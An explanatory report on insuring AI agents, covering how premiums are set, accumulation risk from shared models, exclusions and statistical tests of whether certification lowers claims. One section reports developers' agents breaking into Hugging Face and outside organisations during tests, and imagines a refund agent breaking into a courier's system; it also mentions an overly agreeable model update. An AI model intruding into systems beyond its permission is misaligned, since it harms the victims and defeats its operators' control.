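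A premium also depends on the market. An insurer that wants its first AI customers might charge $9,000 to cover agent A, even though it expects to pay $10,000 in claims. An insurer with no rivals might charge $25,000 for the same coverage. Trout and colleagues describe current AI policies as expensive and in short supply, so today's prices may overstate the risk more often than they understate it.

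Premiums can also change from year to year for reasons unrelated to the customer's safety. Cyber insurers raised premiums after ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, and many careful companies presumably paid more even though their security had not worsened. If the refund agent's premium falls by a fifth next year, the shop's safeguards may have improved, or a new insurer may have entered the market.

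### Accumulation risk

Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. It is a particular concern for AI agents because most of them run on models from three developers. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too agreeable, and withdrew it a week later. If a similar update made refund agents accept any story a customer told them, every insured shop that used the model could start overpaying on the same day.

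Other shared causes include the cloud companies that host the agents, a court ruling that expands liability, and faults in popular software for building agents. Trout and colleagues cite a vulnerability that affected all agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data.

Insurers normally deal with bad luck by selling more policies. If one shop has an unusually bad year, others will have a good one, and the average claim per shop stays fairly steady. This doesn't work when all the shops have a bad year together. Xu and colleagues prove this with a simple model in which a common fault occurs in a given year with probability *q*. The average claim per shop is μ₀ in an ordinary year and μ₁ in a year with the fault. The variance, a measure of how far the insurer's average claim strays from its expected value, has two parts:

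1. The first part comes from luck at individual shops. If each shop's claims have a variance of σ² within either kind of year, the total for *N* independent shops has a variance of *N*σ². Dividing the total by *N* to get an average divides the variance by *N*², which leaves σ² ÷ *N*. This shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds shops.
2. The second part comes from the difference between the two kinds of year. Let *d* be μ₁ − μ₀. The long-run average is μ₀ + *qd*, so an ordinary year is *qd* below it and a fault year is (1 − *q*)*d* above it.
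3. Squaring those two distances and weighting each by its probability gives (1 − *q*)*q*²*d*² + *q*(1 − *q*)²*d*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*)*d*².

The full result is:

variance of the average claim = σ² ÷ *N* + *q*(1 − *q*)*d*²

The number of shops does not appear in the second term, so selling more policies can't reduce it.

Suppose the average claim is $10,000 per shop in an ordinary year and $210,000 in a year with a fault, which happens once in 50 years. The expected loss is then $14,000 per shop. If one shop's claims typically vary by $50,000 because of luck, the insurer's uncertainty changes with the number of shops as follows:

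| Shops insured | Typical variation in the average claim from luck alone | Typical variation including the common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $57,300 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $28,400 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $28,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $50 | $28,000 |

With 10,000 shops, the insurer has almost eliminated the effect of luck, but its average claim still typically differs from the expected value by twice that value. In a fault year, it owes $2.1 billion in claims. If it charges each shop $20,000 and keeps 30 percent for expenses and profit, it has only $140 million from premiums to pay them.

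The insurer needs another $1.96 billion in capital to survive that year, or $196,000 per shop. Investors expect a return on this money even in years without a fault. If they want 8 percent a year on top of what it earns in reserve, the charge is about $15,700 per shop, which raises the premium from $20,000 to $35,700. That charge depends on the insurer's other customers as much as on the agent. A refund agent that fails just as often but runs on a model few other customers use might cost only $20,000 to insure.

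Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is still low or manageable. Each developer offers several kinds of model that fail in different ways, developers fix known flaws quickly, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another developer. A backup is most useful when the main model goes offline. It helps much less when the main model keeps working but makes bad decisions, because the company may not realise it should switch.

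### Excluding foundation-model failures

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the foundation model. In the example, the exclusion would reduce the expected claim from $14,000 to $10,000 per shop and remove the need for the extra capital. The premium would fall 60 percent, from $35,700 to about $14,300.

The agent would be as dangerous as before, but someone who saw only the two premiums might conclude that it had become much safer. The shop would now have to bear the extra $200,000 loss in a fault year. The exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to give a discount to a shop that tests each model update before using it, because the insurer no longer pays for model failures.

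This is a reasonable way to protect the insurer, since a single fault could otherwise leave it unable to pay anyone's claims. Leung and colleagues cite a similar view from Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a co-author of the AIUC study. He thinks insurers may be able to absorb one company's very large AI loss, but can't readily price a provider's mistake that affects many companies at once. Of the obstacles to insuring AI that Leung and colleagues studied, they consider only this one new.

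How much coverage the exclusion removes depends on its wording. A narrow version might apply only when the same fault affects many of the developer's customers at once. But Trout and colleagues suggest excluding failures such as outages, systemic defects and hallucinations that originate in the model. If the refund agent invents a 60-day return period, a broad exclusion could rule out the loss the shop bought the policy to cover.

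The insurer would first have to show that the model, rather than the shop's instructions or data, caused the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the bare model, checking which documents the agent retrieved and reviewing its system prompt. They admit that few claims will be large enough to justify this work. For a $5,000 claim, the investigation could easily cost more than the loss, so the shop and the insurer may argue without good evidence. It is unclear whether AIUC's policies contain such an exclusion.

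### Losses too large for any premium

Ordinary premiums don't reflect the largest possible losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of human control over advanced AI. They believe governments, or a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, would have to cover most of these larger losses.

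American nuclear power already works this way. Private insurers cover the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about another $13 billion, and the government backs both. Like agent B's premium, a plant's premium for the private cover is a poor measure of the chance of a $10 billion accident.

A catastrophe can also do far more damage than its victims could claim for. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce US economic output by several trillion dollars if companies stopped using AI and insurers withdrew cover. Rosanes notes that this is a risk scenario, not a forecast. Trout and colleagues compare it to the aftermath of September 11, when more than $40 billion in insured losses led insurers to restrict terrorism cover until governments stepped in.

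### When developers' agents entered other companies' systems

Two incidents in 2026 show that harm can fall outside the insurance policies businesses buy for their own agents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

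The companies' insurance policies are not public, so we can only infer who would pay. A policy like the shop's would probably not cover any of the direct damage, because the agents belonged to the developers and no customer was using them. This would be true even if the shop's refund agent ran on the same model.

| Possible loss | Policy most likely to pay | Effect on the price of the shop's agent policy |
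|---|---|---|
| The victim's investigation and repairs | The victim's cyber policy, if it covers an attack by an AI agent | None |
| The victim's legal claim against the developer | The developer's liability policy, if it doesn't exclude AI | None |
| The shop's lost sales if it relies on the victim's service | Cover for supplier failures, if the shop has it | Only if the agent policy includes this cover |
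| Harm to people who never learn that an agent saw their data | Probably none | None |

Now suppose the shop's own agent broke into a courier's system while looking for a missing parcel. The shop could argue that its agent had exceeded its authority, which some AI policies cover. The insurer might reply that the foundation model caused the break-in and that the policy excludes foundation model failures. It might also cite an exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing, although nobody at the shop intended the break-in. Trout and colleagues say traditional policies don't deal adequately with harm that an agent causes against its developer's wishes. If hundreds of agents took part, the two sides would have to decide whether that was one claim or hundreds.

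### What a premium can still tell a buyer

Premiums can still help compare agents. Suppose one insurer quotes $12,300 for one refund agent and $73,400 for another in the same week, with the same policy wording, limit and number of conversations. The insurer most likely expects the second agent to cause more losses. An insurer that gets this wrong loses money, so its quote is more credible than a vendor's claim about its own product.

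The ranking may hold for uninsured harm too. An agent that often overpays customers probably also underpays them more often than a careful agent does, because both mistakes can come from misreading the returns policy. The ranking is less reliable when the uninsured harm has a different cause. For example, an agent could calculate refunds accurately but be easy to trick into revealing customers' addresses.

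Evidence from American anesthesiology also suggests that premiums and harm can fall together. After anesthesiologists began pooling claims data, deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that premiums also fell substantially, even though the average payment per successful claim rose. But families notice a death during surgery and often sue, so much of that harm leads to insurance claims. A customer whom an AI agent underpays by $8 is much less likely to make a claim.

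A premium that reflects only part of the harm can still give a customer a reason to buy a safeguard. Suppose a better filter would reduce the shop's insured losses by $8,000 a year and total harm by $80,000, and the insurer lowers the premium by the full $8,000. If the filter costs $5,000 a year, the shop saves money by buying it. If it costs $20,000 a year, the discount is too small to make the purchase worthwhile for the shop, even though the filter would prevent four times its cost in harm.

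Car insurers also inform buyers by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes the results. Buyers can judge a car's safety from its crash rating instead of inferring it from an insurance quote. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 percent lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and attribute much of the improvement to design changes prompted by the ratings. Published failure rates for AI agents could be similarly useful, whether or not the agents were insured.

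### How to compare two premiums

The fairest comparison is to ask one insurer to quote for both agents on the same written terms. If that isn't possible, the buyer needs to know:

- the limit for each claim and for the whole year, and how much the price rises at a higher limit;
- the deductible, and whether repeated errors count as one claim or many;
- the exclusions, especially for bodily injury, data leaks and foundation-model failures;
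- who must prove that the foundation model caused a loss, and what records they need;
- which company and which deployment each policy insures, and whether the certificate covers that same deployment;
- how many conversations each agent handles, and how much money it can move;
- whether an AI error counts as a "professional service" and how the policy treats a vendor's failure, both of which the insurer Chubb advises buyers to check;
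- how much of each premium is for expected claims, and how much for expenses, capital and profit;
- when each insurer gave its quote, and whether it was offering a low price to attract new customers.

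## Testing whether certified agents cause fewer losses

An insurer that bases premiums on an audit assumes that agents with better audit results will cost it less. It can test this by grouping agents by audit result and comparing the number and size of their claims over the following years. The agents compared should do similar work, handle similar numbers of conversations, and have the same policy wording, limit and deductible.

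Most of the work of testing whether certified AI agents cause fewer losses has yet to be done. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn "which controls actually reduce losses" and which tests best predict claims during the market's first, audit-heavy stage. The evidence will arrive slowly because lawsuits can take months or years to resolve.

If AIUC's carriers insure only certified agents, they will have no claims data on uncertified agents for comparison. They could still check whether certified agents that failed fewer tests had fewer claims. To test whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones, they would need claims data from an insurer that covers similar agents without certificates.

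### Better agents or better companies

Certified agents might have fewer claims because certification improved them, for example by exposing faults that the company then fixed. They might also have fewer claims because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, an effect statisticians call selection.

Suppose 1,000 careful shops each have a 1 percent chance of a claim in a year, and 1,000 careless shops each have a 3 percent chance. Only the careful shops get certified, and the audit changes nothing about their agents. The insurer can expect 10 claims from the certified shops and 30 from the others, so it could fairly give certified shops a large discount. But a law that made the careless shops get certified would not prevent any claims.

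A discount that depends on selection is also fragile, because it gives careless shops a reason to apply. If 500 of them passed the audit without changing their practices, the certified group would have 1,500 shops and 25 expected claims, or about 1.7 percent. An insurer that still set premiums for a 1 percent rate would lose money.

A lottery could test whether certification reduces losses or careful companies are simply more likely to get certified. AIUC could take 400 applicants, certify 200 chosen at random and ask the rest to wait a year. Careful companies would be about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in losses would probably be due to certification. Companies that need a certificate to close a sale would refuse to wait, so AIUC might have to offer a lower fee to companies that can wait.

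Comparing each company's losses before and after certification would be easier, but the result would be harder to interpret. A company may apply just after an unusually bad year, when its losses would probably have fallen even without certification. The developer of its model may also have released a better version in the meantime.

### How many policies the test needs

Suppose 2 percent of uncertified policyholders make a claim each year, compared with 1.4 percent of certified ones. One policyholder insured for one year counts as one policy-year. The number of policy-years needed in each group is about:

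*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two claim rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its power. The test needs about 7,300 policy-years in each group, which would produce about 146 claims from uncertified policyholders and 102 from certified ones.

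| Reduction in claims | Claim rate of certified policyholders | Policy-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 73,100 |
| 25% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 30% | 1.4% | 7,300 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 720 |

A test of the 30 percent reduction would take 73 years with 100 certified policyholders and a little over seven with 1,000. Adding more uncertified policyholders would shorten the test, but even with an unlimited number, it would still require about 3,000 certified policy-years.

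ElevenLabs is still the only company publicly known to have both the certificate and the insurance. Its customers' three million agents should not be counted as separate policyholders, because they share a platform and one fault could affect many of them at once. A year without that fault would reveal little about how often it occurs.

The standard and the agents would also change during the test. At its current pace, AIUC would revise its standard 29 times in a little over seven years. Trout and colleagues estimate that it takes about eight months to develop an agent, release it and learn from its use, so about 11 generations would pass in that time. The result would average over many agents no longer in use. It would still be useful if certified agents kept roughly the same advantage in every generation, but the insurer would have to check that too.

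All these numbers are about how often policyholders claim. Comparing the total cost of claims takes much more data, because one very large claim can outweigh dozens of small ones. If the standard deviation of claim size is three times the average claim, the insurer needs about ten times as many policy-years.

### Evidence from security certificates

The closest comparison of certification with insurance claims comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic technical controls against common online attacks. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister says that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to claim on their insurance. An earlier figure of 80 percent came from comparing certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate, according to *Key takeaways from the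 Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), a blog post by the cybersecurity vendor CyberSmart.

Chance is unlikely to explain a 92 percent reduction in claims. If 2 percent of uncertified organisations claimed each year, about 490 policy-years in each group would be enough to detect a reduction of that size. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* counts 27,027 organisations certified in the year to May 2023, so the insurance data would need to include fewer than one in 50 of them.

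Selection bias is a much bigger concern. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate. Those that volunteer for a security check are probably more careful than average. Comparing organisations with the same policy removes differences in cover, but not in how careful they are.

The way organisations get their insurance could also distort the comparison. CyberSmart notes that certification often comes with free insurance. A company that got a policy this way may forget that it can claim, while a company that bought one may have expected trouble. Either effect would make claims rarer among certified organisations even if their security were no better.

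It is also unclear whether the 92 percent figure describes organisations with the certificate or organisations with the controls. The minister applies it to organisations that have Cyber Essentials, while the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* and the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure* apply it to organisations that have the controls in place. A company can install the controls without paying for a certificate. If insurers sorted companies by their controls, the figure is evidence for the five controls but not for the value of certifying them.

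The UK government also commissioned an evaluation of the scheme. The evaluation surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders, interviewed 33 of them and ran a separate comparison survey. CyberSmart reports that 80 percent of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. That is evidence of what customers think of the scheme, but they can't easily know what attacks would have cost them without it.

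HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, publishes breach rates for its own customers. According to its *2026 Trust Report*, 0.38 percent of certified environments reported a breach in 2025, down from 0.59 percent in 2024. HITRUST contrasts these rates with surveys in which 40 percent or more of companies had experienced a breach.

That comparison exaggerates the difference. HITRUST counts breaches only in the certified environment, which may be one part of a company, while the surveys ask about whole companies. One of the surveys also counts attacks as well as breaches. HITRUST requires customers to report breaches, has assessors check holders of its most demanding certificate after a year, and monitors public sources. But a company that wants to keep its certificate has more reason to leave a breach unreported than one answering a survey.

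HITRUST also found that none of the 50 largest American healthcare breaches reported in 2025 occurred in an environment it had certified. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the sector HITRUST certifies. If certification had no effect and certified environments made up 2 percent of those at risk, there would still be a 36 percent chance of finding none among the 50. If they made up 10 percent, the chance would be about 0.5 percent.

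HITRUST's returning customers had 11 to 50 percent fewer weaknesses to correct than its customers overall, depending on the type of certificate. They may have improved by learning from their previous assessment, or the companies with the most weaknesses may have left. HITRUST could run a more useful test by comparing breach rates across the scores it already gives. Its most demanding certificate requires at least 62 points in every area, and the average overall score is about 74. If companies that scored 90 had fewer breaches than those that scored 65, an insurer would have reason to use the score in its price.

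### Evidence from cyber insurers

Insurers can also study one safeguard at a time by comparing customers' answers on application forms with their later claims. For example, a cyber insurer could compare claims from companies that had multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, with claims from companies that didn't. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*, cyber insurers' worries about risk helped make multi-factor authentication an industry standard.

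Such studies can easily attribute lower losses to one safeguard when several caused them. A company that uses multi-factor authentication, for example, probably also has better backups and more security staff. Trout and colleagues also note that policyholders often misunderstand the questionnaires or misrepresent their security, so some answers will be wrong. And once an insurer requires a safeguard from every customer, it can no longer compare customers who have the safeguard with those who don't.

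The insurer could test whether shops whose AI agents have a grounding check face fewer claims over false answers than shops whose agents don't. An auditor's confirmation that the check was running would be better evidence than the shop's answer on a form. The insurer would still need to compare shops with similar staff, refund limits and traffic.

Trout and colleagues rely on broader evidence, the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. An insurer that pays $60 in claims for every $100 it collects in premiums has a loss ratio of 60 percent. The gap between the quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios and the quarter with the highest grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such differences, and conclude that the better insurers also choose safer customers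 and help them prevent losses.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because ranking any set of insurers by results will produce a gap between the best and worst. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that typically varied by 20 points through luck alone. The best five and the worst five would still differ by about 49 points on average, close to the gap in 2019. Luck may affect real insurers less, but showing that would require checking whether the same companies did well year after year.

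A low loss ratio can also come from high prices. If an insurer expects $60 in claims and raises the premium from $100 to $120, its loss ratio falls from 60 to 50 percent without any customer becoming safer. Claims per policyholder would be a better measure of safety.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose over four years by about 70 percent among insured businesses and by 250 percent across the economy. Insurers may have helped their customers avoid losses, but they may also have refused to cover the businesses most likely to have them.

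### Whether the historical precedents were tested

Supporters of AI insurance often point to older technologies that became safer with insurers' help. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers helped found, published a standard in 1996 for a device that cuts power when it detects dangerous sparking. The national electrical code began to require the device in 1999. Trout and colleagues report that US home fires involving electrical failure fell about 27 percent, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

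That trend doesn't show how much the standard contributed, because appliances, buildings and smoking habits also changed. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires, but that estimate doesn't show how many fires they actually prevented. A direct test would compare fires in similar homes with and without the device. Wiring stays in a house for decades, so researchers have time to make that comparison.

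Crash ratings are a stronger precedent because researchers have checked them against deaths. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund (2011) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers of cars with the best rating were about 70 percent less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars with the worst. Careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars, which could explain part of the difference. But the institute tested its own ratings against deaths, which it did not control, and thousands of nearly identical cars stayed on the road long enough to provide the data.

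The anesthesiologists described earlier used malpractice claims to work out safer practices, but AIUC-1 had to start with a standard because there were so few claims to learn from. The share of anesthesia malpractice claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 percent in the 1970s to 32 percent by the 1990s. That is encouraging, but the share could fall without any drop in harm if patients began to sue more often over minor injuries. The separate fall in deaths per patient is better evidence, though it doesn't show how much the anesthesiologists' project contributed, because monitoring equipment and training improved over the same period. AI agents may be harder to study this way because, unlike patients' bodies, they can change between one study and the next.

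Fire-protection grading of towns dates back to a 1915 schedule. The building-code savings described earlier don't show whether these grades predict fire losses, but an insurer could test that by comparing losses in similar towns with different grades. The schedule's long use is some indirect evidence that the grades do predict losses, since an insurer that gave discounts to the wrong towns would lose money. A grade also remains informative for years because a town's water supply and fire stations change slowly.

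The short development cycle of AI agents makes it harder for an insurer to validate a rating with claims, because an agent may be replaced before enough claims arrive. Trout and colleagues see the short cycle as an advantage over cars, which take about ten years, and nuclear plants, which take about 50, and it does let developers fix faults sooner.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

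Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compare AI insurance to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. All three have worked for AIUC. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who study insurance law, argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers in general encourage safety less often than supporters suggest.

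Schwarcz later applied the argument to AI with Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they use the experience of cyber insurance to question whether holding developers liable is the best way to make AI safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they contrast a California bill that would have imposed liability with a later law that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards.

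There are several reasons to doubt that insurers will improve AI safety:

- An insurer knows less about an agent than the company that runs it, and past claims become outdated quickly.
- An insurer that pays to discover which safeguards work may see its rivals copy them for free.
- When insurers compete hard for customers, one that demands expensive safeguards may lose business to one that doesn't.
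- Insurance against crime can encourage crime. A hospital with ransomware cover can more easily afford to pay, which makes it a more attractive target.

Trout and colleagues accept much of this. They blame competition for many of cyber insurance's failures, and note that major cyber insurers formed a partnership to share data only in 2021. They propose that AI insurers share incident data and agree on minimum safeguards much sooner. They expect this to be easier for AI agents, because an agent's hallucination rate is less sensitive than the details of a security breach and goes out of date within months.

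That reply depends on insurers choosing to cooperate, which the sceptics have good reason to doubt. The argument about crime applies less to the refund agent, because most of its expected failures are ordinary mistakes, such as giving a customer the wrong returns policy, rather than crimes committed because the shop was insured.

In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, a writer who works for AIUC leaves open whether insurers will spread good practices or merely use legal manoeuvres to protect their customers from liability.

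The sceptics' case is stronger against the claim that insurance makes agents safer than against using audits to set prices. An insurer could use audit results to identify safer agents and charge them less. Its prices would then be accurate, even if no agent became safer and total harm stayed the same.

### Faster checks with incident data

If an insurer can count the failures that might lead to claims, it doesn't have to wait for the claims themselves. Suppose an uncertified refund agent makes one wrong refund per 1,000 conversations, and a certified one makes 0.7. This is the same 30 percent reduction as before, but detecting it would take only about 148,000 conversations with each agent. If each agent handles one million conversations a year, that takes less than eight weeks.

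Comparing two agents doesn't test certification in general, because any two shops may differ for other reasons. If failure rates among similar shops typically vary by as much as their average, the insurer would need about 130 shops in each group to detect a 30 percent reduction in wrong refunds. The lottery, with 200 certified shops and 200 on a waiting list, would be large enough for that but far too small to detect the same reduction in claims.

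The insurer would have to count failures the same way in both groups. Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail silently by giving plausible but wrong answers. A certified shop with good records will find more of these mistakes, so it could appear less safe than a shop that doesn't look for them. The insurer could correct for this by having the same reviewers read a random sample of conversations from every shop.

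Near-miss counts also need care, because they depend on how many errors staff catch. Suppose two agents at different shops each attempt ten wrong refunds. Staff at the first shop stop eight, leaving eight near misses and two losses, while staff at the second stop none, leaving ten losses. The agents are equally reliable by total attempts, and the difference in completed refunds comes from the first shop's better safeguards.

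Even a large drop in wrong refunds might not reduce claims much if most of the mistakes prevented were $5 errors that nobody reports. The insurer would need to record what each failure cost and, as claims arrive, check which kinds of failure led to them.

### AIUC's incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues tried to measure incidents per unit of use for AI as a whole, the way road-safety researchers measure deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four sets of data: public incident reports, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic on the misuse they detected. Their usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models processed, and companies' spending on access to models.

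The incident index and the usage index both start at 1 in 2023. By 2025, they had reached 3.77 and 19.26, a ratio of 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 percent. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two sets of data each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of them.

This makes it unlikely that one unusual dataset caused the result, but it can't correct a bias that several datasets share. For example, if journalists and lawyers take up a limited number of AI cases a year, recorded incidents will grow more slowly than use even if AI has not become more reliable. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the public incident database is growing.

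They also acknowledge more basic problems. The index covers only three years, and some 2023 data are missing. It mixes harm that occurred with misuse that companies blocked and accusations that plaintiffs have yet to prove. Most of the usage data concern consumers, although the study is mainly about agents in businesses. Companies also have reasons to keep those agents' failures private.

The only comparison that uses incidents and usage from the same company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 percent. Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have become better at finding misuse.

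An insurer would also need to know what the incidents cost. If there are 80 percent fewer incidents per conversation but each costs ten times as much, the expected loss per conversation doubles. The index also doesn't separate certified agents from uncertified ones, so it can't show whether AIUC-1 contributed to the fall.

### Predictions recorded in advance

Insurers can also test their judgement by recording a prediction for each agent before its policy begins. An underwriter who waits until claims arrive can easily find a warning in the audit report that seems obvious in hindsight.

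Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops and predicts 20 claims in the first year. If the claims are independent and the prediction is right, the actual number should be between 12 and 29 about 95 percent of the time. Forty claims would be strong evidence that the insurer had underestimated the risk, or that one fault had affected many shops at once. Comparing predicted and actual claims this way would take one year instead of seven, but it would test whether the overall price is right, not whether certification reduces losses.

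Nuclear insurers once made a good prediction of this kind with very little data. They estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of reactor operation. Trout and colleagues report that a later study found this to be roughly the right order of magnitude, while a government report from the same period had estimated once in 20,000 years.

To test whether audits help, the insurer should record two predictions of each agent's failures and claims. One would use only the type of work, the number of conversations and the amount of money the agent can move. The other would also use the audit results. If the predictions that used the audit results were no more accurate, the insurer would have no reason to let the audit affect the price.
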